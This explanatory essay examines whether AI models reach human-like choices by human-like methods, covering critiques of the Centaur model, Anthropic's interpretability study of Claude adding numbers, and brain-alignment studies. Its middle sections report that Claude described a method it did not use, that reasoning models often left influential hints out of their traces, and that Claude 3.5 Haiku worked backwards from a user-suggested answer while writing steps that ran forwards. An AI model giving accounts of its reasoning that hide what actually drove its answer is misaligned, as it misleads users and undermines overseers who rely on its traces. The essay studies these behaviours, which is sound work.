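Agents in the nudge study earned about as much as people but chose differently. A model can also make the same choices as people by a different method. To check whether it does, researchers can change the task so that the two methods should give different answers, or they can examine the network itself. Several groups have tested Centaur, a language model trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments, by changing the task.

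### Ten million human choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built Centaur. They first rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text. Each transcript contains one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and what they chose. The collection, Psych-101, covers 60,092 people and about 10.7 million choices. The team then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to predict these choices. They kept Llama's original parameters fixed and trained a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15 percent of the original number.

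The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing, and also tested the model on experiments that were not in the training data. They measured fit using the probability a model gives to each human choice, with a lower score meaning a better fit. Binz and colleagues later used the same measure to study post-training. The researchers compared the model with Llama without the extra training and with "cognitive models", which are psychologists' theories of particular tasks written as equations.

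| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story (magic carpets in place of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The structure (three options in place of two) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The whole domain (logic questions from a law-school test) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically assigned about 64 percent probability to the choice a person made, compared with 57 percent for the cognitive models. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the cognitive model did in all but one of the experiments where a cognitive model was available.

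Some of these cognitive models were weak. For the game with three options, the model used parameters fitted to a game with two. It scored 0.98, hardly better than the 1.10 from guessing evenly among the three options. The team also fitted one set of parameters to everybody, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately. Still, Centaur beat plain Llama throughout, and the choice of cognitive model can't explain that result. On new tasks in the larger collection that followed, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's training improved the fit by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

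The 2025 paper claims that Centaur can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. It presents the model as a step towards a unified theory of the mind and leaves turning it into one for later. Binz agreed in The New York Times (2025) that Centaur did not yet offer a new theory, "at least not out of the box".

### A list of 256 digits

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) objected in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that nobody had given Centaur a severe test, meaning one it would probably fail if it did not work like a human mind. Predicting more choices from the same experiments isn't a severe test, because a model that only imitated people's choices well would pass too.

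Researchers tested Centaur by changing the experiments. People can repeat about seven digits, but Bowers reports, in a comment below the blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), that Centaur could often repeat 256. In a reaction-time task, it gave correct responses with a reaction time of one millisecond, or any other time the researchers asked for. Peters (2025), in *Lecture 18*, university slides summarising the critique, adds that Centaur recalled lists of up to 64 digits perfectly and lost the whole list when it failed, whereas people usually lose or swap a few digits.

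Neither result is surprising given how the model works. The digits stay in the prompt, so Centaur can copy them, like the models that repeated 50 digits. Its response time is only a number it writes as part of the text, like the "640 milliseconds" that Pylyshyn's imaginary program prints. (The Centaur team also predicted real response times, from how evenly the model spread its probability over the options. This worked better than the same calculation with Llama or the cognitive models, but it shows only that people slow down where Centaur is unsure.)

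The Centaur team's answer to this critique is available only through Bowers, who reports that *Nature* declined to publish the exchange because the team had acknowledged that Centaur is not a theory and shouldn't be expected to match people in extreme situations. That defence is fair for a prediction tool, which nobody needs to trust far outside its range. It is weaker for a model of memory, because the digit-span test normally uses longer and longer lists and 20 digits is hardly extreme.

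### Taking the task out of the prompt

Other critics suspected that Centaur hardly used the task. People often repeat their last choice or alternate between two keys, so a model could predict their choices fairly well from their past key presses. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could outperform cognitive models even when its prompt left out the task. On other tasks, it did worse than the cognitive models once past choices were removed.

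Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on three altered versions of the four tasks on which it had done best. One version removed the instructions, another removed everything except the choices, and the third replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks when only the choices remained, and on all four in the other two versions. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions.

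The test with the false instruction is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant does next, and the transcript showed the participant repeatedly pressing keys other than "J". A sensible human reader would also stop expecting "J" after a few rounds. Centaur fitted people significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

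Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader version of the test. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, several of which matched their own reproduction of Centaur, and removed parts of the prompt step by step in 27 experiments. They measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing survived:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{altered}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{original}}},$$

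where $k$ is the number of options, $\ln k$ is the score for guessing and NLL is the measure of fit. With two options, guessing scores 0.69. If a model scores 0.50 with the full text and 0.60 with the altered text, then $R$ is about 0.48, so roughly half of what it had learned survives.

| What the model could read | Average $R$ |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
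| The layout and past choices, with vague words for what people saw and were told | −0.12 |
| Past choices, with a bare list of the possible answers | −0.26 |

Blanking out what people saw and the feedback they got accounted for 75.7 percent of the loss, while the instructions accounted for only 12.5 percent. This agrees with Liu and Ding about instructions but is evidence against the idea that past choices are enough in general. Xie and Zhu's result did hold on the two sequential tasks from their study that Oh and Gobet also tested.

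Scores below zero need some caution, though, because a model that had only lost information could still score zero by guessing. These models scored lower, presumably because they made confident predictions about altered text that was unlike anything in their training. Part of the drop may therefore come from the unfamiliar text rather than the missing information. Training a new model on past choices alone would show how well those choices predict behavior, and *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) retrains models in this way.

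### Predicting the next choice and playing the game

Even a model that uses the right information may fail when it has to make its own choices. Suppose a player chooses between two slot machines 100 times. Machine A pays out 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, and after 50 rounds the rates swap. The player chooses A through round 55, then B for the rest of the game. A rule that predicts the player will repeat the previous choice is right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the same rule is used to play the game, starting with A, it chooses A every time and gets 50 payouts on average, compared with 77 for the player's choices.

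*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur on this game. Centaur predicted recorded choices better than Llama did, but when it played the game itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never adapted. Llama's play looked more like the reference data, but those data came from a standard learning equation, so this part of the study doesn't directly compare the models with people. On the card-sorting task with the hidden rule, Centaur made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to an old rule after it had changed and by losing track of the right one.

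The two teams disagree about the horizon task, the game in which GPT-3, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more turns left. Binz and colleagues compared total reward and a fitted exploration parameter, and found that Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues plotted how often Centaur chose the better option on each turn, and found that its choices did not respond to the number of turns as people's do. The turn-by-turn comparison is stricter, because different sequences of choices can produce similar totals, but settling the disagreement would require applying both analyses to the same runs.

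### What a good predictor can do for a theory

The evidence that Centaur predicts human choices well is strong for experiments like those in its training data and moderate for new ones. Critics who doubt that it explains those choices have the better case. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same training would work on any data with some regularity, human or not. The Centaur team showed that the model predicts human players with 64 percent accuracy and artificial ones with 35 percent, but they had trained it on people, and training it on the artificial players might well have reversed the result.

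A predictor can still help researchers find an explanation. In one experiment in Psych-101, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had approved them. The team had another language model read the data and suggest a strategy: count the approvals, and use the most reliable expert to break a tie. Written as an equation, this strategy fitted people's choices better than the three existing theories but much worse than Centaur. The team then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the equation missed, and found that people had picked the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert had approved it. An equation that blended the two considerations fitted as well as Centaur (71.7 against 72.5, where lower is better).

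The final equation is the explanation here, and a reader can understand and test it. Centaur showed that the missing choices were predictable rather than just noise. Oh and Gobet recommend using such models this way, to estimate the noise ceiling for a task, but only for tasks like those in the training data. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories developed on Centaur's simulated choices can carry over to people. The task it used was close to the training data, and each choice was independent of the last, so Centaur's trouble with long sequences of its own choices could not arise.

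### How Claude adds 36 and 59

All of these tests rely on outward behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They trained a second network to reproduce those calculations using "features", units that each respond to something a person can usually recognise, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer.

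Researchers found that a language model used two main parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum's rough size, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other used only the last digits, adding 6 and 9 to get a number ending in 5. Together, the paths gave 95.

The two paths can produce the right answer together without either being able to add. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the last digit is enough to identify 95, with no carrying. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no written sum, such as where the model had to work out the year of a journal's 36th volume. This wider use suggests that the model applies a general method rather than recalling a memorised answer to one problem.

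When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That method is correct and gives 95, but it doesn't match what the researchers had found inside the network. Claude had probably learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text and learned to add separately, by getting sums right, so nothing in its training would have required its explanation to match its method.

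So a correct answer is poor evidence of how it was reached, and a plausible explanation of the method adds little. But the features in this analysis belong to the second network, which only approximates Claude, and the team reports that its method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The result also doesn't show by itself that Claude adds differently from people, since many people would add 60 to 36 and subtract 1 rather than carry the one.

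### How well people can report their own thinking

People also give wrong accounts of their own thinking. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12 percent the pair on the far left. When asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings. None mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

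Other self-reports are more accurate. Siegler (1987), in *The Perils of Averaging Data Over Strategies*, asked young children how they had solved simple addition problems. One common method is to start from the larger number and count up by the smaller one, so 6 + 3 becomes "7, 8, 9". If children do this, their solution times should depend on the size of the smaller number. They did on problems where children said they had counted that way, but much less on the others.

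Siegler's method is a good template for testing a language model's explanations, because we can use an explanation to predict something else about the model. If Claude carried the one, as it reported, sums with a carry should be harder for it than sums without. Self-reports from people and models can therefore be useful evidence, but only after someone has checked them against behaviour or the system's internal workings.

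### Reasoning traces that leave out the reason

Claude explained its addition after answering, but a model writes a reasoning trace before it answers, so the trace might be more accurate. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested the accuracy of traces in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and an accurate trace should have mentioned the hint.

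Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace in 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent. The traces that left it out were longer on average (about 2,060 tokens against 1,440 for Claude), so saving space doesn't explain the omission. Part of a trace's length can therefore come from justifying an answer the model got elsewhere.

Lindsey and colleagues found something similar by examining a model's internal features. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved the cosine of a large number, which it can't compute, and told it that they had got 4. Claude's written steps ran forwards and arrived at 4, but the features showed that it had worked backwards from 4, choosing a value for the cosine that would make the last step come out right.

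But a model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without any reasoning, so it doesn't have to write anything about it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) used harder hints, which helped only if the model carried out a calculation. The traces then nearly always showed the model using the hint. Traces seem to be most trustworthy when the model can't reach the answer without them, and the model in the experiment by Vankov and colleagues could evidently do the sums without them. All these results come from models of 2025 or earlier, and the percentages may well be different now.

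### Separate parts for language and for reasoning

Brain scans show that a set of areas, mostly on the left side, responds strongly to language and hardly at all to arithmetic or logic. Some people who have lost most of their language after a stroke can still do sums and play chess. If language models had a similar division, they would resemble people in how they are organised, not only in their answers.

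In *The LLM Language Network* (2024), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues looked in 18 models for units specialized for language. Using a test from neuroscience, they compared each unit's response to sentences with its response to lists of made-up words, and picked the units with the largest difference. Some units will always rank highest, so this ranking alone does not show that they matter for language. The researchers therefore switched these units off, and the models' performance on language tasks fell sharply. Switching off the same number of random units did little harm.

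In some models but not in others, the same approach also found specialised units for reasoning and for understanding other people's thoughts. The division between language and the rest is therefore the better supported resemblance, but it is a coarse one. A model and a person could both handle language separately and still process it differently, and knowing which units matter for language doesn't tell us what those units do.

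### Brain activity during video games

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 32 people who had learned simple video games in a brain scanner. The players saw coloured squares on a grid and had to find out what each colour did. The models got the same information as text.

The models needed about as many moves as people to win a level for the first time, while AI systems that learn a game by trial and error needed far more. To win the same level again, people needed a median of 32 moves and the models needed 45 to 88, a difference that a study of first wins alone would have missed. Smaller Qwen models often replayed their first winning route move by move, even when their own trace included a shorter one. The DeepSeek models hardly ever did this.

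For the brain comparison, the researchers showed each model what a player was seeing at a given moment and recorded the network's internal numbers before it wrote anything. They then fitted a regression to predict the player's brain activity from these numbers and tested it on held-out data. In visual areas, the strongest models reached correlations of about 0.07 to 0.10. The best trial-and-error system stayed below 0.015, and untrained networks with the same design as the reasoning models did far worse than the trained ones.

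A correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1 percent of the variation. Scanner data are very noisy and similar studies get similar figures, so a result this low isn't a failure. But each player's game went differently, which made it hard to estimate the noise ceiling (the best fit possible with data this noisy), so nobody can tell how close 1 percent comes to it.

Botos and colleagues conclude that the match between the models and people reflects how the models represent the current state of the game, rather than how they learn or plan. The researchers cleared the models' memory between moments and did not let them reason, so planning could not have contributed to the match. Cutting the record of earlier moves to a tenth made almost no difference, nor did leaving out the general hints about how such games work.

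Such a match could arise without a shared process. Suppose an area of the brain becomes more active as an enemy gets closer. The regression will predict that activity from any system whose internal numbers contain the enemy's distance, whether the system plans ten moves ahead or moves at random. The model that best predicted brain activity, a mid-sized Qwen, was also not the one that played most like people. Concluding from the brain data that the mechanism is shared would be the same backward inference that Guest and Martin criticised.

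The same caution applies to Centaur, whose internal numbers predicted brain activity better than Llama's did, although nobody had trained it on brain data. Its extra training had apparently made information that matters in such tasks easier to read out. The prompt can also affect how well a model matches brain activity. *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts about what to do with prompts about why. In models built to choose actions, only the action prompts made a unique contribution to the match with players' brain activity.

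### Making rival processes disagree

A test can distinguish two processes only if they would produce different results. For example, carrying gives 95 for 36 + 59, and so does Claude's method, which combines the sum's rough size with its last digit. Correct answers therefore can't show which process was used. The following tests might, if we consider each process in its simplest form.

| Test | If the system carries | If it combines a rough size with a last digit |
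|---|---|---|
| Compare sums with and without a carry | Carrying makes them harder | Little difference |
| Look at the errors on 42 + 31, which is 73 | 63 is unlikely, since there is no carry to forget | 63 and 83 are the likeliest errors |
| During 36 + 59, replace the internal result for 6 + 9 with the one for 4 + 2 | 86 | 96 |

The comparison in the first row needs only new items, and researchers can also run it on people. It is the easiest to misread, though, because sums with a carry may differ from sums without one in other ways, such as having larger digits. Errors give more specific evidence about the process, but a good model makes few of them on short sums. With an open-weight model, a researcher could look at the second most probable answer instead.

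The last row is the strongest test because the researcher changes one step and leaves the question alone. In the carrying process, 4 + 2 gives a 6 and nothing to carry, so the tens add up to 8 and the answer is 86. In the other process, the rough estimate is still between 88 and 97, and the only number in that range that ends in 6 is 96. Interventions can also mislead, because switching off part of a network may disturb unrelated processes, or another part may take over and make the first look unimportant. Changing one result into another and predicting the exact new answer, as here, is more convincing than showing that damage lowers the score.

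The result would also hold only for the conditions of the test. A model may use rough sizes and last digits when it answers at once, but carry digits when it writes out its working. This would fit with the larger gpt-oss model writing longer traces for sums with a carry.

Researchers cannot swap one intermediate result for another in a person's head, so evidence about how people add has to come from errors, response times, brain scans and people with brain injuries. This evidence often shows that different people, or one child on different days, solve the same sum in different ways. A researcher therefore has to specify which people and which of their methods before asking whether a model adds as people do.
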